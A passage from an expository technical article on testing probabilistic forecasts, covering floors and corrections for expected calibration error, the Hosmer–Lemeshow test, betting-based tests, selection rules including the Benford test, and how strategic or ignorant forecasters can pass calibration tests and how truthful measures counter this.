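| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If every forecast had its own group, the ECE would be the average distance between each forecast and its outcome (0 or 1), and an honest forecaster's expected ECE would be 0.33. With a fixed number of groups, that expected ECE shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, but only in proportion to 1/√n. With ten groups, it takes about 5,100 forecasts for 95% of honest forecasters to meet a pass mark of 0.02. Any fixed pass mark also favours forecasters who use fewer probability levels, which gives forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities.

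### Correcting for the floor

The tester can find the floor by simulation. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, evaluate AI models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers. They keep each model's stated probabilities, draw 200 sets of artificial outcomes as if those probabilities were correct, and call the average ECE of these sets the "null ECE". They then divide the real ECE by the null ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model, this ratio averages 1 and can reach about 1.5 by chance. That is consistent with the ten-level example, where the 5% pass mark is 1.4 times the floor. Almost every combination of model and question in the benchmark had a ratio above 1, often several times higher.

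The floor has to be recalculated for every forecaster because it depends on how the forecasts are distributed over the groups, as Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*.

Subtracting the floor from the observed ECE doesn't give the true error, because chance inflates a small error much more than a large one. In a group of 100 forecasts of 45%, chance produces an average gap of 4.0 percentage points even if the true frequency is 45%. If the true frequency is 55%, the average gap is 10.1 points, only 0.1 more than the true gap of 10. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the overestimate may differ between models for this reason, and describes its correction for the ordinary ECE as a heuristic.

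Squared gaps are easier to correct because the expected squared gap in a group equals the squared true error plus the variance of the observed frequency. The tester can subtract that variance whatever the true error is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that, for n honest forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected average squared gap over K equal-width groups is almost exactly K/(6n). With ten groups and 1,000 forecasts, that is 0.0017, or a root-mean-square gap of 4.1 percentage points.

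Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, remove the floor by multiplying the errors of different forecasts in the same group. For an honest forecaster, each product averages zero. Their confidence interval has to account for the estimate being much more precise when the forecaster is calibrated. For example, after the coin forecaster's 10,000 flips, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005. If the coin is fair, the measured squared gap is typically about 0.000025. If the true gap is 0.05, the measured squared gap varies by about 2 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.0005, which is 20 times as much. Error bars for ECE often come from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was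 small.

All these methods depend on the choice of groups. Wide groups can hide errors that cancel within them, while narrow groups contain too few forecasts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of groups that gives the least biased ECE grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, use upper bounds on the bias to derive an optimal number, which is proportional to the cube root of the sample size.

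For forecasts of whole distributions, Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates the largest number of groups that still gives a reliable test. The test sorts the PIT values into equal-width groups and compares the counts. Let ε be the area between the density of the PIT values and the uniform density, and R the acceptable sum of the risks of a false alarm and a miss. The maximum is

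n²ε⁴ / (8z²)

where z is the normal quantile at 1 − R/2. In Kipnis's example, the density rises and falls by 20% in 50 regular waves, so ε is 0.127. With 5,000 forecasts and R = 10%, the tester can use up to 303 groups. With only 10, 25 or 50 groups, every group would contain a whole number of waves, and the error would be invisible however many forecasts there were.

Chatterjee and Barber avoid choosing groups. They sort the forecasts by size, multiply each error by the error of the next forecast in the list, and average the products to get a measure they call rankECE. The products average zero for an honest forecaster, so rankECE has no floor, and with enough data it converges to the squared ECE of any fixed forecaster. In one of their examples, the true probability alternates between 20 percentage points above and 20 below the forecast, with 25 cycles over the range of forecasts, so the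 squared ECE is 0.04. Using ten groups would detect at most 0.016 of that 0.04, even with unlimited data, while the expected rankECE is at least 0.038 with 10,000 forecasts.

In exchange, rankECE is less sensitive to errors that change slowly with the forecast, because it uses only neighbouring pairs. With 1,000 forecasts spread evenly over the range, Chatterjee and Barber's large-sample test rejects at the 5% level when rankECE exceeds about 0.0095. A steady error therefore has to be nearly 10 percentage points to have a 50% chance of being detected. Multiplying all pairs within ten groups, as Sun and colleagues do, lowers this to about 4 points. Chatterjee and Barber also give a test whose false-alarm limit holds exactly at every sample size, but its threshold in this case is higher, at about 0.025.

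No method can measure the ECE of every possible forecaster. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, the true probability could jump arbitrarily from one forecast to the next, and no amount of data would distinguish this from chance. Chatterjee and Barber show that if the forecasts can take any value in some interval around 50%, then for every estimator there is a case where its average differs from the squared ECE by at least 0.125, regardless of sample size. A useful estimate must therefore rely on some regularity or risk being too low. *V-ECE* (2026) takes the second approach, fitting a correction to the forecasts on one part of the data and measuring the improvement on another, so a poor fit can only lower the estimate.

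### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

A tester who wants a verdict instead of an estimate can use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is popular in medicine and epidemiology. For each group, the tester computes

(observed events − expected events)² / expected events

and adds the same quantity for the non-events. If all the forecasts in a group are equal, the two terms combine to S(k)²/V(k), the square of the Z statistic for that group. The test therefore adds up the squared Z statistics. For g groups of honest forecasts, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with g degrees of freedom, or g − 2 if the tester fitted the forecasting model to the same data. With ten groups, an honest forecaster scores 10 on average and exceeds 18.3 about 5% of the time.

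This threshold allows for the number of groups, so an honest forecaster is no more likely to fail than with a single group. But using more groups reduces the test's power. If the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, a single test of the whole record has an even chance of failing the forecaster after 9,600 flips. If the tester first divides the flips into ten equal groups, reaching the same chance takes about 23,000 flips.

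The result of a Hosmer–Lemeshow test can depend heavily on how the tester groups the forecasts. Using the Taiwanese credit card data, Henzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict default on 12,000 customers, recalibrated its forecasts by isotonic regression on another 12,000, and tested both sets of forecasts on the remaining 6,000. They ran the test in 80 versions, combining five methods of grouping with every number of groups from 5 to 20. All 80 rejected the original forecasts. For the recalibrated forecasts, the p-values ranged from essentially 0 to 0.91, and about half the versions rejected at the 5% level. With 12 groups, the p-value was 0.15 or 0.91 depending only on whether forecasts exactly on a boundary went into the lower or the upper group.

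One of the five methods gave a p-value near zero for every number of groups. Isotonic regression produces many identical forecasts, and this method broke ties by placing customers who defaulted before those who did not. When a group boundary fell among tied forecasts, defaults tended to go into the lower group and non-defaults into the upper group. Because the grouping used the outcomes, the chi-squared distribution did not apply. But even the methods that grouped customers by forecast alone produced p-values from 0.00 to 0.91.

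The e-value version bets against the forecasts with a fitted curve and needs no groups. It gave an e-value of 7 × 10^28 against the original forecasts and 20.04 against the recalibrated ones, just above the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level. When Henzi and colleagues averaged the recalibration over 100 resampled data sets, which makes the fitted curve more stable, the e-value fell to 6.14. Their test also involves an arbitrary choice, because it splits the sample at random. They repeated it with 500 random seeds, averaging over 10,000 splits each time, and nearly all the e-values for the first recalibration lay between 16 and 27. The test therefore rejects those forecasts with some seeds and not with others, although the evidence hardly changes.

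A bettor limited to curves that never fall can still detect essentially any miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 40% when the true probability is 60%, and 60% when it is 40%. The true curve falls, so the bettor can't use it. The best permitted curve is flat at 50%, which is still closer to the truth than the forecasts are. Betting on it gives an average log-growth of 0.061 per forecast, compared with 0.081 for a bettor who knows the truth. Henzi and colleagues prove that for any miscalibrated forecasts, some rising or flat curve beats them in this way. After n forecasts, the log-wealth of their ideal test is on average at least nD − C√n · ln n, where D is the growth rate of the best permitted curve and C is a constant, so the gains eventually exceed what the bettor loses by having to learn the curve.

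### Betting on chosen features

Splitting by forecast level can miss errors that depend on something else, such as the day of the week. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) design a betting test for such errors in quantile forecasts. For example, the 70% quantile of a shop's sales tomorrow is the number that sales have a 70% chance of staying at or below. If the forecasts are correct, sales stay at or below them on 70% of days, whatever the bettor knew beforehand.

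For a quantile level a, let B_t be 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 if it is above. The bettor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ_t(B_t − a)

which is an ordinary bet against a forecast of probability a. The stake λ_t is a weighted sum of features known before the outcome, such as whether the shop has a promotion, and the bettor adjusts the weights after each day. The weights also show which features reveal the error.

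A bettor can't make money from errors that depend on features the bettor doesn't see. Antonov and colleagues illustrate this with a "sticky coin", whose next result depends on the last one. Suppose outcomes fall below the forecast median half the time overall, but 60% of the time when the previous outcome was below its forecast and 40% when it was above. A bettor who always uses the same stake has no edge. One who knows these probabilities and looks at the previous outcome gains 0.020 in log-wealth per forecast and reaches 20 times the starting wealth after about 150 forecasts. The uninformed test remains valid, but its failure to reject is little evidence against errors it couldn't have detected.

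To check for false alarms, the researchers simulated 1,000 series of daily sales over 1,460 days and used the true quantiles as forecasts. The rejection rates stayed close to the 5% limit across 99 quantile levels. They also tested Chronos-2, a widely used time-series model, on sales from 1,115 Rossmann stores. Bettors that used no features rarely rejected its forecasts at the middle quantile levels. Bettors that used promotions or Saturdays as features rejected far more often. In simulated sales data, promotions and prices were the most revealing features.

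Using every feature at once didn't always help, because the bettor then has more weights to learn. Another option is to give each feature its own bettor and average their wealth. If only one of ten bettors succeeds, it has to multiply its money by 200 instead of 20. Since wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 77% longer.

### Which subsets a tester may check

Features and groups both select subsets of the record. As in Dawid's theorem, a selection rule includes or excludes each forecast using only what is known before its outcome. Let w_t be 1 if the rule includes forecast t and 0 otherwise. For an honest forecaster, the expected value of w_t(y_t − p_t) is zero because w_t is fixed before the outcome. The cumulative error on the selected forecasts is therefore a martingale, and all the bands for S_n apply to it, with V_n computed from the selected forecasts.

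Even a slight dependence on outcomes can ruin a test, as the tie-breaking in the credit card data did.

An honest forecaster can still fail a test that demands a pass on every conceivable subset, even if the rules for choosing subsets can't look ahead. Suppose the forecaster says 50% before each flip in an endless run of fair coin flips. Someone could have written down the positions of all the heads beforehand by luck, and on that subset the forecaster was wrong by 50 points every time. For any particular list of positions fixed in advance, the probability of such a failure is zero. But there are uncountably many lists, and in every possible record the forecaster fails on at least one of them.

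A tester with a finite record can't solve this problem by widening the tolerance for each subset. A record of n flips has 2^n subsets, so dividing a total false-alarm probability of 0.05 equally among them leaves 0.05/2^n for each. Every possible result of n or fewer fair coin flips has a probability of at least 1/2^n, so the test could never reject anyone.

An honest forecaster can pass even an endless list of rules if the list is countable, meaning that the tester can number the rules 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the probability of failing each rule is zero, the probability of failing at least one is also zero. To keep the risk of any false alarm to at most 5%, the tester divides that 5% among the rules, just as stitching divides it among epochs. This works even if the subsets overlap.

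This widens each band much less than you might expect, because a band's width depends on the logarithm of its share. The table shows the normal mixture band with ρ = 300 for the coin forecaster when a rule has selected 10,000 flips.

| Rules with equal shares | Band for each rule, in heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±152 |
| 10 | ±190 |
| 1,000 | ±248 |
| 1,000,000 | ±317 |

Using a million rules only doubles the tolerance. For an infinite list, the j-th rule can get a share of 5%/(j(j + 1)). The first rule then has a band of ±164 heads and the thousandth ±317, so the tester should put the most important rules first.

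### The Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues use selection rules to define good probabilities for mathematical statements whose truth nobody has had time to compute. Their example uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of more than seven trillion threes, and people will probably never learn its first digit.

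For any n, the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 either is 1 or isn't, so no chance is involved. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and the share of powers of 3 that begin with 1 is log10(2), or about 30.1%. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of leading digits in many collections of numbers. For someone who can't compute the digit, 30.1% seems the only reasonable probability. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a certain time limit and the probability it gives to the first digit being 1 approaches log10(2) as n grows.

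A programmer could pass by writing 30.1% into the program, so the researchers wanted a method that would also work for other sequences of statements. The right answer depends on more than the overall frequency, because 30.1% would be a bad forecast if a quick calculation could show that the digit is usually 1 when n is even. The definition therefore has to exclude patterns that a fast program could exploit.

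Let S be an infinite set of statements, each of which can be proved or disproved, and suppose a program can recognise the members of S within a time limit T. A selection rule is any program W that decides within the same limit whether to include a statement. Let k(W) be its length in bits, and r(m, W) the share of true statements among the first m that it selects from S. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that

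|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(ln ln m) / √m

for every rule W and every m from 3 up to the number of statements W selects. The factor k(W) gives longer programs more leeway. The time limit prevents a rule from simply working out which statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the first-digit statements form such a pattern.

They do prove that coin flips pass. Suppose each statement in S is independently "true" with probability p. For one rule W, let Φ be the largest value that |r(m, W) − p|√m/√(ln ln m) ever reaches. By the law of the iterated logarithm, Φ is almost surely finite, so for any small ε there is a number b that Φ exceeds with probability at most ε. The same b works for every rule, because the flips a rule selects behave like flips of the same coin.

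The next step bounds the chance of much larger deviations. For Φ to exceed 2b + 1, the record must first exceed b, and then the later flips must deviate by more than b on their own. The later flips are independent of the earlier ones, so the chance of both is at most ε². Repeating the argument shows that Φ exceeds 2^j · (b + 1) with probability at most ε^(2^j).

The last step adds up the risks over all programs. Fewer than 2^(2^(j+1)) programs have a length between 2^j and 2^(j+1) bits. With c = b + 1, each breaks the tolerance with probability at most ε^(2^j), so the total risk for this range of lengths is at most (4ε)^(2^j). The sum over all j goes to zero as ε does. So, with probability one, some c works for all programs at once.

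The researchers' algorithm finds the right probability for any irreducible pattern. To judge a new statement, it considers every short program that accepts the statement as a possible reference class, such as "statements about first digits". For each candidate probability P, it looks for a reference class in which the frequency of true statements is close to P. It then uses other programs as objections, narrowing the class to subsets where the frequency might differ. The algorithm measures every discrepancy in units of the tolerance, penalises long programs, and chooses the P whose worst objection is weakest. It is far too slow for practical use because it has to run every short program on every earlier statement.

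### A smaller allowance for complicated rules

The factor k(W) is larger than necessary. The proof shows only that the chance of Φ exceeding x falls exponentially in x. The number of programs also grows exponentially with their length, so x must grow in proportion to k(W) to keep the total risk finite. But the chance of a large deviation in coin flips falls faster, exponentially in x², like the tail of the normal curve.

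To check this, divide the selected flips into stretches from M to 2M, for M = 4, 8, 16 and so on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the cumulative error exceeds x√(M ln ln M) anywhere in a stretch is at most

2e^(−x² ln ln M) = 2(ln M)^(−x²)

Once x is above 6, a violation at m = 3 is impossible, because three flips can't produce a large enough error. The sum over all stretches is then at most a constant times e^(−0.32x²). Now set x = c√k(W). There are at most 2^k programs of k bits, so their total risk is at most a constant times

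2^k · e^(−0.32c²k) = (2e^(−0.32c²))^k

The sum over all k goes to zero as c grows, so coin flips almost surely satisfy the definition with √k(W) in place of k(W).

The larger factor is harmless for Garrabrant and colleagues because it admits more sets of statements as irreducible patterns, which makes the theorem about their algorithm stronger. A tester who wants to catch bad forecasts is better off with the smaller factor, the square root. If c = 1 in both cases, a 100-bit rule has to select about 2.7 million flips before the original tolerance shrinks to 10 percentage points, compared with 23,000 when the square root is used.

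Sharing out the false-alarm budget gives a still better tolerance, and one without an unknown constant. Suppose no program is the beginning of another, which Garrabrant and colleagues also require of their encoding. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−k(W)) over all programs is then at most 1, so the tester can give each rule a share of 5% · 2^(−k(W)). Putting this share into the stitched formula for a fair coin gives a half-width of about

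0.85 · √((ln ln(2m) + 3.8 + 0.5k(W)) / m)

The length of the rule is now added to the iterated logarithm instead of multiplying it. The tolerance for a 100-bit rule falls to 10 points after about 4,000 selected flips. At 10,000 flips it is 6.4 points, three times the 2.1 points allowed when testing a single rule. An honest forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever failing any of the infinitely many rules.

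The allowance can't grow much more slowly than √k(W). Among all programs of slightly more than k bits, one contains the results of the first k flips and selects only the heads. On the roughly k/2 flips it selects, the forecasts are off by 50 percentage points, so a tolerance that is safe for honest forecasters has to permit an error that large for a rule of that length.

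## How a forecaster can pass without honesty or knowledge

Suppose a forecaster begins by saying 0%. Before each later forecast, they compare the number of events that have happened with the sum of their past forecasts. If the number of events is larger, they say 100%, and otherwise they say 0%. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses this rule to introduce a family of methods in which every forecast is chosen to correct past errors.

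The rule amounts to repeating the last outcome. If the cumulative error S_n is 0, the next forecast is 0%, so S_n rises to 1 if the event happens and otherwise stays at 0. If S_n is 1, the next forecast is 100%, so S_n stays at 1 if the event happens and otherwise falls to 0. S_n therefore never exceeds 1. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, an honest forecaster is typically 50 heads off, while this forecaster, who knows nothing about the coin, is at most one head off.

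Most other tests detect the trick quickly. On a fair coin, half of the forecasts are wrong, so the first wrong one comes after two flips on average. Any bettor with money on the other side then wins an infinite payoff. Grouping the forecasts by probability also works, because about half of the forecasts in both the 0% and 100% groups are wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.5.

### Records that stray too little

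The law of the iterated logarithm doesn't apply to this forecaster, because forecasts of 0% and 100% leave V_n at zero. A subtler forecaster, to whom the law does apply, says 53% before each flip of a fair coin if S_n is positive and 47% otherwise. These forecasts push S_n back towards zero by an average of 0.03 heads per flip. The average size of the cumulative error settles at about four heads, however long the stream runs, whereas an honest forecaster's is about 40 after 10,000 flips. Such a record stays within every band on S_n in the earlier sections.

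According to the lower half of the LIL, an honest forecaster's S_n can't stay this close to zero. Each honest error averages zero whatever S_n is, so nothing pulls S_n back toward zero. If something does pull it back, the sign of S_n helps predict the next error, and a bettor can profit from that. For example, a bettor who knows that the coin is fair can bet against the 47% and 53% forecasts, choosing tails when S_n is positive and heads otherwise, and multiply their money by 20 in about 1,660 flips.

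A tester can also check whether a forecaster's error strays too little. A fair coin has slightly less than a 5% chance of staying within 30 heads of an even split throughout its first 10,000 flips. A tester who plans this check in advance can therefore reject any coin forecaster whose error never exceeds 30 heads during those flips. The check has about a 95% chance of catching the forecaster who leans by three points. Checking only the final total would give much weaker evidence, because an honest forecaster's record ends within four heads of an even split about 7% of the time.

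Smaller corrections are harder to detect. They can also help a forecaster pass some tests that group the forecasts, such as those based on the smooth calibration error. This measure multiplies each error by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast, adds up the results, and takes the largest total that any choice of weights can produce. The weights for two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do, so tiny changes in the forecasts hardly affect the result. For the forecaster who leans by three points, the smooth calibration error after 10,000 flips is about 13 heads, compared with an average of about 40 for an honest one. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) describes a stronger result that Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024. With suitable small corrections, a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error after n fair flips to a power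 of ln n, while the honest forecaster's grows like √n.

### Ville's sequence

Frequency tests can miss a sequence that strays too little from the expected frequencies. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed defining a random sequence by its frequencies. In a random sequence of heads and tails, for example, half the results should be heads in the long run, both overall and in every subsequence that a permitted selection rule picks out. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, recall Jean Ville's 1939 objection that such a sequence can still violate the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads should stray from one half as the sequence grows.

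For any countable list of selection rules, Ville's theorem provides a sequence in which the share of heads tends to one half on every infinite subsequence the rules select. Someone who always says 50% therefore passes every frequency test on the list. But heads never outnumber tails in this sequence, so S_n is never positive, whereas the law of the iterated logarithm (LIL) requires an honest forecaster's record to keep returning close to the upper envelope.

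The construction in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* also limits how far heads can fall behind. The basic form keeps the shortfall to at most order n^0.63, and a small change lowers that bound to order n^ε for any chosen ε above zero. For small ε, the record therefore also strays too little below zero.

A very simple bettor can expose this sequence. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes 1 on tails at even odds before every flip, stopping if the money runs out. As long as the betting continues, the bettor's wealth is

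1 + (number of tails) − (number of heads)

In Ville's sequence heads never take the lead, so the bettor never goes broke. The bettor's wealth also grows without limit if the list includes, for each k, the rule that selects every flip made when tails are exactly k ahead. If the lead of tails stayed bounded, there would be a largest lead k that occurred infinitely often. All but finitely many flips made at that lead would then be heads, so the frequency of heads on that subsequence would be 100% instead of the required 50%. On a fair coin, the same bettor has exactly a 5% chance of reaching 20 before going broke.

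A tester with a finite record can use the same idea. The chance that heads never lead during the first 10,000 flips of a fair coin is about 0.8%.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Perdomo and Recht's method also works for much more demanding tests than the one on S_n. Suppose the tester measures the errors with a list of features, such as whether it is a weekend or how close the forecast is to 30%. The tester multiplies each error by the values of the features and adds up the results, which gives one running total per feature. Before each event, the forecaster works out the direction in which any given forecast p would move these totals. Let G(p) be the sum, over all past events, of

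(past error) × (similarity between the features then and the features now, if the forecast is p)

If G(1) is zero or more, the forecaster says 100%. If G(1) is negative and G(0) is zero or less, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise, G changes sign between 0 and 1, and the forecaster uses binary search to find a forecast at which G is zero. With a single feature that always equals 1, G is S_n, and the forecaster just repeats the last outcome.

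With each of these choices, the new error can't point in the same direction as the accumulated ones. The sum of the squared totals therefore grows by at most M² per event, where M is the largest possible length of the list of features. After T events, the length of the totals is at most M√T. The typical length for an honest forecaster is at most half of that, so the two are of the same order. The defensive forecaster's guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, provided only that the features change continuously with the forecast.

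Perdomo and Recht argue that this is a legitimate way to forecast. A forecaster who knows how they will be evaluated can optimise their score directly, and a score can be guaranteed without assuming that the future will resemble the past. They also prove that, for many purposes, users can treat the outcomes as if chance had drawn them with the stated probabilities. Suppose an insurer pays €1,000 for every rainy weekend day, and "weekend" is one of the features. The average payout will then match the average implied by the forecasts, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T.

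This defence works for purposes that the features cover. The insurer can set a correct average premium, but customers who know which weekends will be wet could buy insurance only for those. The forecasts needn't contain any information about which weekends those are, and a test that uses only the listed features can't show whether they do.

### Repairing a record with certain events

Forecasters who know the true probabilities can also have a reason to misreport them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with events in groups of three. The first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the example into three long blocks, which makes the repair easy to follow.

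In a test with 10,000 fair coin flips, then 10,000 events that are certain not to happen, then 10,000 that are certain to happen, an honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100% in the three blocks. The only calibration error comes from the flips, where the number of heads differs from 5,000 by an average of about 40. The honest forecaster's expected ECE is therefore about 40/30,000, or 0.0013.

Now suppose there were 5,040 heads. To improve their score, the forecaster keeps saying 50% for the first 80 events of the second block, knowing that none will happen. The 50% group then contains 10,080 events, of which 5,040 happened. If there had been 4,960 heads, the forecaster would have said 50% for 80 events of the third block instead. Either way the ECE is exactly zero, although 80 forecasts were deliberately wrong by 50 points.

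With groups of three, the forecaster can offset each coin flip within its group. After heads they say 50% for the second event, and after tails they say 50% for the third. Every group then has two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of those two events happens. The forecaster's calibration record is perfect, but a third of the forecasts are off by 50 percentage points. A bettor who notices the pattern can double their money in every group and have more than 20 times their starting money after the fifth.

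The incentive to forecast dishonestly remains even when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for all independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error over T forecasts is at least of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of ln T. They found similarly large gaps in every standard calibration measure they examined. Proper scoring rules, such as the average squared error, reward honesty, but they aren't calibration measures in the usual sense, because a forecaster who honestly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has an average squared error of 0.25 however long the record becomes.

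Haghtalab and colleagues make repairs unreliable by scoring random subsets of the events. The tester flips a fair coin to decide whether each event counts, computes the smooth calibration error of the events that do, and averages this error over all possible selections. In the three-block example, the expected penalty is about 28 for the honest forecaster and about 20 for the strategic one. Misreporting now reduces the penalty by less than a third instead of to zero, because a repair that balances the full record doesn't balance a random half of it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under this measure the honest forecaster's penalty is always within a constant factor of the lowest possible penalty.

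### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure for sequential forecasts can entirely remove the incentive to misreport, even if the events are independent. A measure is complete if the expected penalty goes to zero when pairs of forecasts and outcomes are drawn independently from any calibrated distribution. It is sound if the expected penalty stays above some positive number when the distribution is miscalibrated.

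The proof compares two kinds of record in which the outcomes are fair coin flips. In the first, the forecast is always a 50% chance of heads. In the second, the forecast is 50% whenever the coin lands tails and 100% whenever it lands heads. The second kind is miscalibrated because the coin never lands heads when the forecast is 50%. A complete and sound measure must therefore give the second kind a higher expected penalty if the record is long enough.

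Suppose we change the first kind of record into the second, one position at a time. The expected penalty must rise at some position m. The change at m affects the record only if flip m is a head, in which case the forecast goes from 50% to 100%. So after at least one history of earlier forecasts and outcomes, a forecast of 50% for event m has a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 100% when event m is sure to happen and fair flips follow.

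An honest forecaster could arrive at this history if the earlier events with a forecast of 50% were fair coin flips and those with a forecast of 100% were certain. If event m is also certain, the honest forecast for it is 100%, but someone who says 50% after this one history, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected penalty overall.

The gain can be extremely small because the history may be very rare. For T forecasts, the proof guarantees a gain of only 4/(T · 2^T) times the difference in penalty between the two kinds of record. For 100 forecasts, that is about 3 × 10^(−32) times the difference.

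The problem arises because the forecaster can react to earlier outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful for forecasts made as a batch, where the forecaster cannot use one forecast to offset the error in another.

Gokul and colleagues also show how to come very close to truthfulness in the sequential case. They take the smooth calibration error per forecast and subtract a tolerance of T^(−α), with α below ½, counting any negative result as zero. An honest forecaster's error shrinks like 1/√T, which is faster, so in a long record the remaining penalty is almost always zero and there is nothing to repair. But strategic forecasters within the tolerance would also have a penalty of zero, and so no reason to be honest. The researchers therefore add the average squared error with a small weight, also T^(−α). If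 the true probability is p and the forecaster says r, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

which is lowest when r equals p.

In the three-block example with α = 0.4, the honest forecaster's average error is 0.13 percentage points, within the tolerance of 1.6 points, so repairs bring no benefit. Honesty is now the better strategy, because 80 false forecasts of 50% raise the total squared error from about 2,500 to 2,520.

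A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee of truthfulness but a wider tolerance, so the measure misses more miscalibration. The general proof gives a conservative bound on the expected honest penalty before the squared error is added. The bound is exp(−T^(1−2α)/32), which with α = 0.4 falls below 5% only at about 8 billion forecasts. For 10,000 fair flips, the actual chance that an honest forecaster's error exceeds the corresponding tolerance of 2.5 points is about one in two million.

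Truthfulness is harder to combine with guarantees for people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, consider measures that limit how much worse such people can do than if they had always acted on the overall frequency. They prove that if such a measure also gives the coin forecaster a penalty of at most order √T, then on some streams an honest forecaster's penalty is of order T while a strategic one's is of order √T. This happens because decisions can change abruptly at a threshold, as when someone takes an umbrella only if the chance of rain is at least 50%. Most of the conflict disappears if small random disturbances keep the true probabilities from falling exactly on such thresholds.

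### Passing an announced test without knowledge

Someone with no knowledge of the events can pass too, by choosing each forecast partly at random. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run even if an adversary picks the outcomes, as long as the adversary must fix each outcome before seeing the random choice. The randomness is needed because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points, and equal forecasts would all miss in the same direction, so their errors wouldn't average out.

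Vovk and Shafer extend this from calibration to any test based on betting. Before each event, the tester announces a stake M(p) for every forecast p the forecaster could make. The forecaster then draws p at random, and Nature chooses the outcome y without seeing the draw. The tester gains M(p)(y − p).

If the forecaster knew the probability q with which Nature would make the event happen, they could forecast q, and the tester's expected gain would be zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a game with finitely many moves where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can limit the opponent's expected gain to some amount after learning the opponent's random strategy can also do so without learning it. So the forecaster can draw the forecast from a single probability distribution that keeps the tester's expected gain practically zero whether or not the event happens. The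 theorem needs a finite list of forecasts, so the forecaster uses a grid and makes it finer over time. Using the grid adds at most ε/2^n to the tester's expected gain in round n, or ε in total.

For example, suppose the tester always stakes 1 on the event if the forecast is below 50% and 1 against it otherwise. For any single forecast, one of the two outcomes gives the tester a gain. But the forecaster can choose between 49% and 50% by flipping a fair coin. If the event happens, the tester gains 0.51 or loses 0.50, and if it doesn't, the tester loses 0.49 or gains 0.50. The tester's average gain over the coin flip is 0.005 whether or not the event happens. Replacing 49% with 49.9% reduces it to 0.0005.

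The forecaster's random choices make each of the tester's bets fair or unfavourable, so the tester's wealth is a supermartingale, up to a small error from the grid. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, multiplied by 1 + ε. Apart from the factor 1 + ε, an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities has the same guarantee.

If the stakes change continuously with the forecast, the forecaster needs no randomness. They can forecast 100% if M is positive everywhere, 0% if it is negative everywhere, and otherwise a probability at which M is zero. The tester then never gains. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed this method in 2005, and Perdomo and Recht's search for a forecast with G(p) = 0 comes from it.

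If a bettor announces a rival probability q_t, the forecaster only has to repeat it to pass. A tester who bets by Laplace's rule can therefore never reject a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, both will keep giving probabilities near 50% and never detect the pattern.

Requiring a record to stray far enough from the forecasts doesn't help either, because the forecaster can defend against bets on violations of the law of the iterated logarithm in the same way. To pass several tests at once, the forecaster treats them as a single bettor who divides the starting money among them. Vovk and Shafer warn that this becomes impractical for very long lists of tests, because each test's share of the money is tiny. They suggest that such forecasts describe the past rather than predict the future.

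### Making a test harder to fool

A tester can demand, before the first outcome, a complete theory that gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if such a test has a deadline, an ignorant expert can pass any version that an informed expert is likely to pass. The minimax argument applies to whole theories at once. If the expert knew the process generating the data, they could submit it as their theory and pass with a probability of, say, 95%. An expert who doesn't know the process can therefore pick theories at random in a way that passes with practically the same probability on every possible record.

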